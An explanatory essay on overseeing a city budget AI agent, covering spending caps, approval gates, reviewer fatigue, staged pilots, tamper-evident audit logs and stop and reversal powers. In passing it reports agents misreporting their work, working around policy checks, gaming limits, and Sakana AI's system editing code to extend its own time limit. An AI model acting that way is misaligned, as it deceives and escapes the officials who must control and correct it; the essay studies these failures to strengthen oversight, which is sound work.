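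Financial regulators already require similar controls. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tests agents against limits taken from existing law. One is a US securities rule that requires brokers to use controls to prevent erroneous or excessive orders. Another, from European and Chinese fund rules, caps how much of a portfolio can go into one investment, for example at 20%. The cap applies to the total holding, so splitting a purchase into many small ones doesn't avoid it.

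The table shows how six kinds of limit, with invented settings, would affect the twelve transfers if the agent kept trying to move $45,000 every Monday.

| Limit | Setting | Transfers that go through | Money moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per transfer | $50,000 | 12 | $540,000 |
| Ban on crossing funds | No transfers between funds | 12 | $540,000 |
| Expiry date | 30 days after the first transfer | 5 | $225,000 |
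| Cumulative cap | $100,000 a year out of any item | 2 | $90,000 |
| Protected item | Nothing may leave sidewalks | 0 | $0 |
| Read-only access | The agent can't post transfers | 0 | $0 |

Lowering the cap on each transfer might not help, because the agent could post more transfers each week. A ban on transfers between funds doesn't help either, because sidewalks and drains are paid for from the same fund.

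Protecting the sidewalk budget would have stopped all twelve transfers, but the council would have had to think of it in advance. Councils are more likely to protect debt payments or a popular library than an item nobody expects to be cut. Read-only access would also have stopped the transfers, but a person would have had to post any that the agent proposed, so the city would have lost the speed it may have wanted from an agent.

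An expiry date ends the agent's authority unless someone renews it. It is a crude control, and a 90-day limit would not have stopped any of the twelve transfers. Its main benefit is that a named person has to review the agent again, which matters if whoever set it up has left.

The cumulative cap seems the best fit for this case because it allows small, quick transfers but prevents them from gradually depleting one item. It should count all money that leaves an item, whether staff or software posts the transfer. If it counted only direct transfers from sidewalks to drains, an agent could move the money to street lighting first and then to drains. The length of the period it covers also matters, as the three-month window in Tower Hamlets showed. And an agent that can read the cap might post a final $10,000 to reach exactly $100,000.

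These limits apply to good and bad transfers alike. In a very wet autumn, the third $45,000 transfer might keep a street from flooding, but the cumulative cap would still block it. A city that uses hard caps therefore also needs a quick way to get a decision from someone with the authority to exceed them.

### Testing the agent before it can move money

A city could test an agent before giving it access to the ledger. The usual test is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring method. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks for one that a public body could rely on. They wanted realistic public sector tasks, linked together as they are in real work, and scores that covered cost and fairness as well as success. None of the papers met all of these criteria. Only 1.9% reported any measure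 of fairness, 20.7% reported cost, and just one paper reported both.

They used a language model to classify the papers, after checking its labels against their own on a sample of 54. The labels agreed poorly on whether a benchmark linked its tasks together. The researchers argue that this doesn't threaten their conclusion, because the model generally counted more papers as meeting their criteria than they did. However, it labelled only 15.2% of the sample papers as relevant to the public sector, compared with 23.5% in the human labels, so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. It is still unlikely to have missed a suitable one, because so few papers measured fairness at all.

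Little seems to have changed since January. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026), from June, repeats that no evaluation accurately measures how well agents handle administrative tasks. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, helps agencies choose between language models but doesn't test budget agents. The nearest match is a private-sector benchmark, *CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on construction finance and includes a guard on the movement of money. It judges an agent by the final state of the accounts and forbids some final states. This check would have caught the model that described a balanced budget but submitted an unbalanced one.

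A city can also build a test from its own records. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) describes a test for agents with vague instructions. The researchers made sets of files for four public services, including a participatory budget, and planted problems such as missing data or an unfair distribution that an agent could find by comparing records. Ten models worked on the files under instructions such as "Do what you want." They read the records in 96.9% of these runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When the researchers asked for a summary of the files, 86% of runs produced something, but only half had read the main records first.

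So most of these models would probably do nothing if given a vague goal. When the researchers told the agents to look at the files and see what needed doing, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on at least one of the planted problems in 87% of its runs. It also wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35% of its runs. Many of the other models were small, and newer ones may well act more often. If so, errors like these would matter more than inaction.

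The city could test a budget agent by loading last year's ledger and drain reports into a copy of its finance system and letting the agent run. It should repeat the test many times, since one run can differ a lot from the next, and test again whenever the vendor changes the model or anyone rewrites the goal. The test also has to simulate enough time to show how the agent's decisions add up. An agent that moved $45,000 to blocked drains on a single Monday would pass almost any check, and the loss to sidewalks would become obvious only after it had done the same on several more Mondays.

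## Requiring human approval before money moves

Testing won't find every fault, so a city may also want an approval gate, where the agent must stop until an authorised person approves a transfer. The gate can block a bad transfer, but only if the approver notices that it is bad. Research on people who supervise software suggests that they often miss its errors.

### One transfer at the gate

Suppose the agent in the sidewalk example needs approval on the third Monday before it can move another $45,000 from sidewalks to drains. It submits a proposal that names the two budget items, the amount and the reason. The proposal should also give the running total, so the reviewer can see that this transfer would bring the total taken from sidewalks to $135,000.

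The reviewer then needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, because the agent's summary may not match what it submits. In Damle and Faltings' tests, one model described a list of three projects and submitted a list of five. The finance software can show both balances and all earlier transfers straight from the ledger, next to the original reports of blocked drains.

The reviewer also needs legal authority. In North Carolina only the budget officer can make a transfer between appropriations, so an analyst's approval would not make it lawful. The software should check who is logged in, and the city should name a deputy in advance if the law allows one.

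If the only choices are to approve or reject, a reviewer who has doubts but doesn't want a street to flood will probably approve. The approval step should also let the reviewer approve a smaller sum, ask for more evidence or send the question to the council.

The city must also decide what happens if nobody responds to a proposed transfer. If the proposal lapses, no money moves without approval, which protects the council's authority. But the drainage budget might run out during a storm while the finance officer is on a plane, so the request should go to the deputy after a set time. If the transfer goes through by default, reviewers only have a right to object, and a busy reviewer can let every transfer through by doing nothing.

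After a reviewer approves a transfer, the finance system should post it once, exactly as the reviewer saw it. Before posting, the system should check the balances again, because the sidewalks manager may have signed a contract since the agent wrote the proposal. The agent should have no login that lets it post transfers itself. If it had one, the approval requirement would be just another instruction that the agent might fail to follow.

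### Nobody starts and approves the same payment

Finance offices required approval for payments long before AI. Under a rule called separation of duties, the employee who starts a payment can't also approve it, so someone who invents a supplier and bills the city needs a colleague's help to get the money. The colleague may also catch honest mistakes, such as an extra zero.

An agent that starts transfers therefore shouldn't approve them, but a city could break this rule without noticing. In the sidewalk example, the agent works under the authority of the public works department, so if that department's director approves its proposals, the same department starts and approves every transfer. The director is also unlikely to notice that the agent's goal leaves out sidewalks, because their own department set up the agent.

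*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends a related rule, that nobody should oversee an agent whose output benefits them. That excludes the drains manager. The sidewalks manager has the opposite interest, so would be worth consulting but shouldn't make the decision. The finance officer is the obvious choice.

A second agent could check the arithmetic and confirm that both items belong to the same fund. But if it runs on the same model as the first, it may make the same mistakes, so its approval shouldn't replace a person's. Separating duties is hard in a finance office of two or three people, even for ordinary payments. An agent could make it easier by preparing the transfer, which leaves a person free to review it.

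Separation of duties catches honest mistakes because two people are unlikely to make the same one independently. A reviewer who accepts whatever the software suggests doesn't provide that independent check.

### When the agent has to stop

A city can require human approval based on the amount of a transfer, the total a budget item has lost, the type of item, or how novel the transfer is. The table applies hypothetical settings to the twelve transfers of $45,000 and assumes the reviewer approves each request.

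| Gate | Setting | When the agent stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Any transfer over $50,000 | Never | The agent can make many smaller transfers |
| Cumulative total | Each time an item's losses pass another $120,000 | 3rd, 6th, 9th and 11th transfers | Nobody reviews the early transfers |
| Type of item | Any transfer out of sidewalks | All twelve transfers | Someone must list the item in advance |
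| Novelty | The first transfer between two items that year | 1st transfer | Nobody reviews repeats |

When the consequences of a transfer don't depend on its size, the type of item is a more useful trigger for human approval than the amount, even though the amount is the easiest trigger to set. For example, a city might require approval whenever the agent touches bond money or a grant, or takes any step that commits money to a contractor.

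A novelty gate is meant to catch unexpected behaviour, such as a transfer from a budget item that has never lost money. But after one approval, it can stop flagging similar transfers. The reviewer who approved the first transfer in a very wet week would not be told about the next eleven, even if the rain had stopped. A cumulative gate has nearly the opposite weakness, so the two work well together. Using both would have stopped the agent five times in twelve weeks, including at the start.

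Unlike a cap built into the finance system, an approval requirement lets a person allow the transfer. It therefore suits cases where the right decision varies from one transfer to the next, but each request takes some of the reviewer's time.

### Forty proposals a day

Suppose a city's agent sends the finance officer 40 proposed transfers every working day, or 10,000 over 250 days. If 2% are wrong, the officer receives 200 bad proposals. An officer who catches 60% of them stops 120 and approves the other 80.

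Without the gate, all 200 transfers would have gone through, including the 120 that were rejected. Stopping a transfer at this point costs almost nothing, whereas undoing it after the city has hired a contractor might mean a lawsuit. An official who can reject each transfer before it takes effect also has a stronger legal claim to be the one making the decision. The city can use the rejections to learn what kinds of mistakes its agent makes.

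However, a finance officer who spends three minutes on each of 40 proposals a day needs two hours to review them. Spending ten minutes on each, which is still not long for a decision about public money, takes six hours and forty minutes.

Reviewers also reject good proposals. If the finance officer wrongly rejected 3% of the 9,800 good ones, there would be 294 mistaken rejections, compared with 120 correct ones. Most of the rejected transfers would then have been fine, and the departments waiting for the money would soon complain.

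The 2%, 60% and 3% are all invented. Researchers know most about the second, how often reviewers catch mistakes, though mostly from settings other than budgets.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 documents that called for people to oversee government algorithms, including 23 laws and bills. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by software, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and some required oversight to be "meaningful", though none defined that word. Green also cited the proposal that became the EU AI Act, whose Article 14 covers human oversight. Green concluded that these policies assume people can reliably judge when an algorithm is wrong, and that the vast majority of research contradicts this.

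Human reviewers sometimes trust an algorithm too much and sometimes too little. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Two popular remedies did poorly. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it, and explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more.

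Green argues that weak oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame onto its human operators. The solution to a system that needs constant correction is to improve it or stop using it.

Most of this evidence concerns decisions about individuals, such as suspects and defendants. A budget reviewer can check a balance against the ledger, so some errors should be easier to catch. Judging whether drains need the money more than sidewalks do is harder. Green would leave that judgment to people, because Green accepts algorithms for pure predictions but not for decisions that balance a prediction against other aims. On that view, the agent could forecast blocked drains, but a person should choose the transfer.

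Green acknowledges that staff who screened child welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The study of those staff, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), notes earlier findings that complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely too much on software, while having to answer to others makes them rely on it less. A finance officer who has to clear 40 proposals in a morning is under time pressure, and may not have to answer to anyone for those decisions.

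Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested automation bias more directly. They showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, and found no automation bias. In a second experiment, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers call this selective adherence.

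A budget reviewer could do something similar by questioning cuts in most neighbourhoods but accepting them in one they already think badly of. This reviewer would reject plenty of proposals and look conscientious. The number of rejections therefore doesn't show whether an approval step works, so a city should also check which neighbourhoods' cuts the reviewer approves.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. So if a city lets staff approve a transfer with one click but requires a written explanation to reject it, it has made bad transfers easier to approve.

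None of these studies tested an agent that moves budget money. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* reviewed 91 widely cited papers on AI in government and found none that studied agents empirically. It warns that findings about accountability for chatbots don't carry over to agents, because a person can review each chatbot answer, while an agent may act across several systems without anyone reviewing each step. It also questions whether Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's conclusions hold for language models, since a written argument may persuade an official more than a single score does.

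An approval gate restores some of that review, so the older research probably applies better to an agent with a gate than to one without. But the reviewer sees only the proposal, after the agent has decided which reports to read and which budget items to compare. If the agent never considered taking the money from street lighting, the reviewer couldn't tell from the proposal.

### Approval fatigue

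A reviewer who starts out careful may not stay that way. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. They argue that supervising an agent also erodes the skills the job requires. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails.

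A finance officer who chose transfers personally would learn which managers exaggerate and which projects always start late. After two years of approving an agent's proposals instead, the officer might no longer know this, and an officer hired during that time would never have learned it.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which reviewers' fatigue affects the agent as well as the transfers they approve. If a vendor trains its agent on approvals, the agent may learn to write the kind of proposal that tired reviewers accept, one with a confident tone and little detail.

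*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper whose evidence on agents comes largely from self-reports and early studies of programmers. It considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and replies that agents ask for permission to act, whereas search engines only return results to evaluate. Finance officers may adapt better than programmers did because they have long approved other people's payments. However, they are used to proposals from colleagues whose habits they know and who couldn't write 40 proposals a day.

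Approval rates are a poor way to detect fatigue. In the invented workload, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of proposals, because 98% are good. The reviewer who misses 80 bad ones would approve 98.8% if they rejected no good ones, and someone who approves everything unread would approve 100%. A high approval rate may mean that the agent is good, that the reviewer has stopped looking, or both.

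### Making the gate work better

One way to measure a reviewer's attention is to add known mistakes to the agent's output and check whether the reviewer catches them, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. A finance office could plant one bad proposal a week, in a form the ledger would refuse to post. After 50 weeks, a reviewer with a true catch rate of 60% would have caught about 30. The estimated rate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, but the test would easily distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

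The city could also track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a finance officer whose manager counts minutes per proposal can leave each one open without reading it.

Another remedy is to have the finance officer read the balances and the drain reports and write down how much to move before seeing the agent's figure. Green also considers this approach promising. It would be too burdensome 40 times a day, but reasonable for a few large or unusual transfers. Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI, so a city that asks reviewers what they prefer may end up with a less effective approval process.

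For small transfers, the agent could collect a week's proposals and present them together. The reviewer would then see the total effect on sidewalks instead of one harmless request at a time. The reviewer should still be able to reject a single transfer, or the easiest response will be to approve everything.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, task rotation and regular practice without AI. One day a month, a finance officer could choose transfers from the raw reports and compare those choices with the agent's. This would keep the officer in practice and test the agent.

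*Computer Says No* (2021), on how organisations use algorithmic advice, notes that people examine a decision more thoroughly when they feel accountable for it, and suggests putting them in direct contact with the people it affects. A city could show each proposal to the manager who would lose the money and let that manager comment before the finance officer decides. If the money would come from sidewalks, the sidewalks manager has a strong reason to look for mistakes that the agent and the finance officer might miss.

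Sending the reviewer fewer proposals helps only if the city sends the right ones. Suppose it requires approval for only 8 of the 40 proposals each day, or 2,000 a year, and the reviewer uses the extra time to catch 90% of the bad ones they see. The original gate stopped 120 of the 200 bad transfers. To stop more, the smaller gate must receive at least 134 of them, because 90% of 134 is just over 120. If it received only 100, it would stop 90, and 110 bad transfers would go through instead of 80. The triggers that select transfers for review therefore matter as much as the reviewer's attention.

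Cities could also require a second reviewer for the riskiest transfers. If that person independently caught 60% of the 80 that the first one missed, 32 would remain. The benefit would be smaller if the second reviewer saw the first one's approval and assumed that someone had already checked.

Green would go further. Before relying on a reviewer, an agency would have to justify in writing its use of the algorithm, show that its proposed oversight works, and then win approval through a public process. For a budget agent, the council could conduct that review and ask for the results of the planted-error tests.

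### Loosening the gate in stages

A city could collect some of that evidence by starting with strict approval and relaxing it as the agent proves reliable. Utah is trying this with medicine. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne and oral medicines.

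Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, quotes a somewhat different plan from the company. Under that plan, two physicians independently approve each of the early prescriptions, and the final sample is 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a human. To reach the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing. The requirement for state approval is the most useful for a city to copy, because it stops the company from relaxing its own approval requirements. In a city, the council or the auditor could give this approval, but the department that runs the agent should not.

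Other Utah pilots have different thresholds. Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, which a physician reviews in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. Some cases always go to a human, such as when the AI detects suicidality or pregnancy, or when the patient asks for a person. Doctronic uses AI to renew nearly 200 common medications, and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. A city could likewise count each type of transfer separately, so that an agent with a good record on office supplies would still need approval to move money for sidewalks.

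A clean record over 100 transfers does not rule out a 1% rate of serious errors. An agent with that error rate would still have a 37% chance of making 100 transfers without a serious error (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Over 250 transfers, the chance falls to 8%.

Counting cases is also a poor way to measure experience when an agent works quickly. At 40 proposals a day, a budget agent would finish Utah's first stage in two and a half days and make its 500th proposal in the third week. Nolla's first stage must last at least four weeks and its second at least eight. A city would need longer, because an agent that did well in a dry July might do badly in a wet autumn, or in the last month of the financial year, when departments hurry to spend their remaining money.

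Relaxing human approval in stages has critics in Utah. On 20 April 2026 the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that in such pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That describes the plan accurately, and whether it is a flaw depends on how well the AI performs once physicians stop approving each case.

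The pilots haven't yet produced enough evidence to answer that question. About three months after Doctronic's tool went live, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. But practitioners were still authorising every request, and the state had no robust evidence of benefits. Nolla's minimum periods prevent its final stage from beginning before late December 2026.

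Agreement rates are also less reassuring for budgets than for prescriptions, because each transfer out of sidewalks leaves less money for sidewalks, whereas one patient's acne cream doesn't use up another's. A reviewer might agree with each of the first several transfers, giving the agent a perfect agreement rate, and the city would then relax its checks just as the total became a problem. The city should therefore keep a cumulative gate at every stage. While people review transfers only afterwards, the agent should also have no access to purchase orders, because a contractor could start work before the weekly check. If the vendor changes the model or the city rewrites the goal, the agent should go back to the first stage, because its record comes from a different system.

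## Audit logs and the power to reverse a transfer

As a city relaxes its approval requirements, it relies more on finding bad transfers afterwards and reversing them. Even strict approval leaves some of this work, because reviewers sometimes approve transfers they should reject. To find a bad transfer, staff need an audit log, a record of the agent's inputs, actions and resulting changes. Someone also needs the authority to reverse the transfer, and must do so before the city commits the money to a contractor.

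### What to record

An ordinary ledger entry for one of the sidewalk transfers might show only the date, the two budget items, the sum and a login. If a colleague had made the transfer, the finance officer could ask why. But the agent that ran in October may be using a different model with a different goal by spring, so it may not be able to explain the transfer.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends that organisations record technical details, such as the model version and settings, together with the human decisions behind them. In its example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which version gave the advice, what instructions it had and who approved them. In many organisations, they would have to piece this together from software tools,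 configuration files and emails. A city could easily have the same problem, because the vendor might hold the records of the model version, public works those of the agent's goal, and the finance office those of the approval.

The table shows a record for the third Monday of the sidewalk example, with invented details. The city requires approval once the sidewalk budget has lost more than $120,000, so this transfer needed the finance officer's approval.

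| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Weekly schedule, Monday 19 October, 2:00 a.m. |
| Data used | 31 reports of blocked drains, by report number; ledger balances at 2:00 a.m. |
| Goal and weights | "Safe and reliable streets"; savings 0.55, equity 0.45; set by the public works director on 1 September |
| Model | Name, version and settings; last changed on 28 September |
| Options rejected | Take the money from street lighting; move only $20,000; refer the question to the council |
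| Refused attempts | $60,000 from sidewalks to drains, over the $50,000 limit |
| Sum moved | $45,000 from sidewalks to drains; $135,000 out of sidewalks so far |
| Legal authority | The council's rule on staff transfers |
| Approver and time | Finance officer, 9:40 a.m.; posted at 9:41 a.m. |

Drains outrank sidewalks at a weight of 0.55 but not at 0.45, so an auditor would want to know who chose that weight. The rejected options show whether the agent considered taking money from anything other than sidewalks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends logging rejected plans, along with the agent's inputs, its use of tools and the influence of the information it retrieved.

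Refused attempts are easy to leave out of a log because they move no money. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the email and then gets a person's approval. Anyone who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent was working around the check. In the sample record, the failed attempt to move $60,000 suggests that the agent chose $45,000 partly because of the limit. The finance officer would probably want to know that before approving the transfer.

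The legal authority should come from a list that the city's lawyer maintains, since an agent could cite a rule that doesn't apply.

According to Nian and colleagues, an auditor has to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They point out that omitting a single field can make a rule impossible to check. If the city's log has no field for the approver, an auditor can't use it to check whether the right official approved a transfer, however many entries it contains.

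### The agent's own reasons

As many of these entries as possible should come from the finance system and other software outside the agent. If someone asks the agent in March why it took money from sidewalks in October, it will probably give a sensible answer. But the agent will compose that answer when asked, and the answer may have little to do with what happened in October. Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and call them a poor substitute for reliable records.

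Reasoning that the agent wrote during the original run is somewhat better evidence, because it can't have been tailored to a later complaint. It can still be wrong, as it was in Damle and Faltings' tests, but it is worth keeping because auditors can check its claims. If the agent wrote that sidewalk spending was behind schedule, for instance, they can compare that with the ledger.

Running the agent again wouldn't settle the matter either, since its choices can vary between runs. If it chose $45,000 again, that would show only that the choice was repeatable.

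### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. It recommends letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and using storage that either accepts only new entries or reveals any changes. The cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST has also called for logs that agents cannot tamper with, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026).

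An agent can damage its records without malice. Passi and Singh recount how Sakana AI, a software company, tested a system that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When its experiments ran too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A budget agent with permission to manage files might likewise delete old log entries because the disk was full.

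Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, entries can be added but not deleted or reordered. The third level links entries with hashes, which are short codes calculated from an entry's contents. Each entry includes the previous entry's code, so if somebody changed $45,000 to $4,500 in the third entry, its code would no longer match the copy in the fourth. At the highest level, digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the original system.

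Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the later codes after making a change. A city could guard against this by sending the latest code to its external auditor every evening. Speed is no reason to skip such protection, because in Nian and colleagues' tests, checking each action in advance and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Yet only two of the existing approaches they surveyed protected their records in this way. (Even the best protection only preserves what went into the log, including any false entries.)

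Complete logs also create a privacy problem. Reports of blocked drains may include residents' names and addresses, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that full logs are an attractive target for attackers. The sample record therefore lists report numbers, which an authorised auditor can look up, instead of residents' details.

### Public records and the external auditor

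Public records laws in US states generally cover records that a city makes or receives while doing public business, whatever their format. A budget agent's log would very likely count. The city would then have to keep it for a set period and provide it on request, except for any parts the law exempts.

Auditing a transfer may be difficult if the vendor stores the log. If the vendor deletes entries after 90 days, the record of a transfer on 5 October would disappear on 3 January. An external auditor who arrived in September, after the city's financial year ended on 30 June, would be eight months too late to see it. Passi and Singh advise organisations to secure access to logs, the right to an independent assessment and clear retention periods before they adopt an agent, so that an investigation doesn't depend on the vendor's goodwill. A city would have to put these terms in its contract, because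 the EU AI Act's requirement for automatic logging covers high-risk systems, which probably don't include a budget agent.

An external auditor, often an accounting firm or a state official, normally tests a sample of transactions. That would work badly for the twelve sidewalk transfers, because each one was for $45,000, under the $50,000 limit, and would show no violation on its own. The auditor should also add up the money taken from each budget item and check who changed the agent's goal, weights and model during the year. If the log has consistent fields, a short program can do this for every transfer. The program can't determine whether moving the money to drains was justified, and by September the budget year has already ended.

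### Oversight between approvals

Someone in the city therefore needs to read the log during the year. To examine whether public bodies are set up for such work, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from different agencies, three federal, two state and one municipal. The officials described oversight that starts with an event, such as a new project, a new kind of data, a new feature or a move from prototype to wider use. The project team then consults specialists in data protection, cybersecurity or accessibility, who can veto the project, but oversight largely stops after approval.

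None of the twelve Mondays in the sidewalk example would count as such an event. The agent used the same data and features each week, so under this arrangement nobody would have had a reason to look at it again after the first approval.

Schmitz and colleagues identify five governance tasks for organisations that use agents: dividing responsibility across departments, keeping the agents' activity visible, evaluating agents before use, securing them and auditing them. They argue that separate compliance offices can't keep up with the number of events an agent produces, so the departments that use agents should do more of the daily oversight, with some central coordination. This can conflict with the principle that the department starting a transfer shouldn't also approve it. The public works department could reasonably look for faults, such as two reports of the same blocked drain, while the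 finance officer keeps the power to approve and reverse transfers.

Six interviews can't show how common these arrangements are, especially as only one official worked for a municipal agency. All six had also taken a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated, so they were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. The interviews covered existing oversight of digital projects, and the researchers inferred from them how well that oversight would handle agents. Still, the pattern is familiar from budgeting, where officials approve a budget once and check it much later.

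### What checking afterwards can miss

Passi and Singh studied oversight in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers were testing how well AI agents did ordinary lab tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers noticed the problem only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

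A budget agent could make a similar mistake by estimating the whole city's need for drain repairs from one neighbourhood that reports even minor flooding. If the total happened to be about right, a reviewer who checked only the total would miss the mistake. The same method might send money to the wrong place the next month.

But reviewing every step takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. If each of the twelve sidewalk transfers produced a log that long, the logs would total almost 87,000 words, about the length of a novel. This is a good reason to put the main facts in a short record like the one above and keep the full log for investigations.

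Passi and Singh conclude that people can oversee an agent effectively only if they know what it can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it and can intervene in time. They also distinguish between steering the agent before a run by setting its instructions and limits, monitoring it during the run, and auditing it afterwards. Steering requires people to anticipate problems, monitoring requires them to keep up with fast software, and an audit may come after the damage.

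The laboratory made monitoring manageable by focusing on a few telling signs. In another task, a researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A finance office could similarly plot the money left for sidewalks each week. After four or five transfers, the plot would show a steady fall that anyone could see without reading the log. The comparison is limited because the laboratory was testing agents on set tasks with known answers, and a city budget has no known correct answer to check against.

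### Who may stop the agent

A finance officer who notices the falling budget line may want to stop the agent before it runs again, but someone must have both the means and the permission to do so. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) analysed 1,213 reported incidents of harm or near harm from AI. In about 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. Where something did, 87% of the stops came from institutions, such as a company that withdrew its product, a regulator or a court, and 13% came from a technical cutoff built into the system.

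Perez also looked at cases where a stop was feasible but missing. In most of them, the missing part was legal or institutional authority. For agents and other highly autonomous systems, it was usually the technology (30 of 35 cases). However, 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about budgeting software. The underlying database also contains only reported incidents, so it may omit problems that somebody stopped quietly. Two language models did the initial classification, and they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of cases.

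Even a stop button that anyone may press can go unused. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell on an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. A city should therefore give specific people the job of stopping the agent, even if it also lets others do so. The finance officer, a deputy and whoever is on call for IT would be sensible choices. The sidewalks manager, whose department has the most to lose, should also be able to stop it.

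A mistaken stop usually does little harm, because stopping the agent moves no money and staff can still make urgent transfers themselves. Restarting the agent is riskier, so the city should leave it to the finance officer, who should first find out what went wrong. Perez reviewed forty laws and other governance documents on AI and found that none fully explained when a stopped system may resume.

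The safest way to stop the agent is for the finance system to cancel its login, because the agent then can't post or propose anything, whatever its instructions. Telling it to stop may not work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 81 cases in which people lost control of an agent, and in 45 of them control failed through the same channel that people used to give it instructions. Some vendors also don't document a way to stop their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found a documented way to pause or stop only 20 of 30 agents.

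### Reversing a transfer before the money is committed

Someone has to post a reversing entry to return the money to the sidewalk budget, even if the city has cancelled the agent's login. That entry is also a transfer and needs the same legal authority as the original. If only the budget officer may move money between the two appropriations, nobody else may post the reversal.

The $50,000 limit could make the transfer harder to reverse. Returning all $540,000 from drains to sidewalks in one entry would exceed the limit, so staff would need either a council vote or eleven separate entries. A limit on the total leaving any item could also block the reversal, because the money would be leaving drains. The council could avoid this by exempting exact reversals made within, say, 30 days.

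The larger problem is encumbrance, because staff can't reverse a transfer with a simple entry once a purchase order has committed the money. Suppose the drains manager issues a purchase order for the full $45,000 on the Friday after each Monday transfer. The council receives a monthly report, and the first one arrives on Monday 2 November. By then, the agent has moved money on 5, 12, 19 and 26 October, and purchase orders issued on 9, 16, 23 and 30 October have committed all $180,000. The only transfer that staff can still reverse with a simple entry is the fifth, which the agent posted that morning.

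If transfers are spread evenly over a 30-day month and the city commits the money five days after each one, a monthly report arrives in time to reverse only about one transfer in six. Reporting every two weeks raises this to about one in three, and weekly reporting to about five in seven. Where transfers must be reported at the council's next regular meeting, as in North Carolina, members therefore learn what happened, but often too late to undo it.

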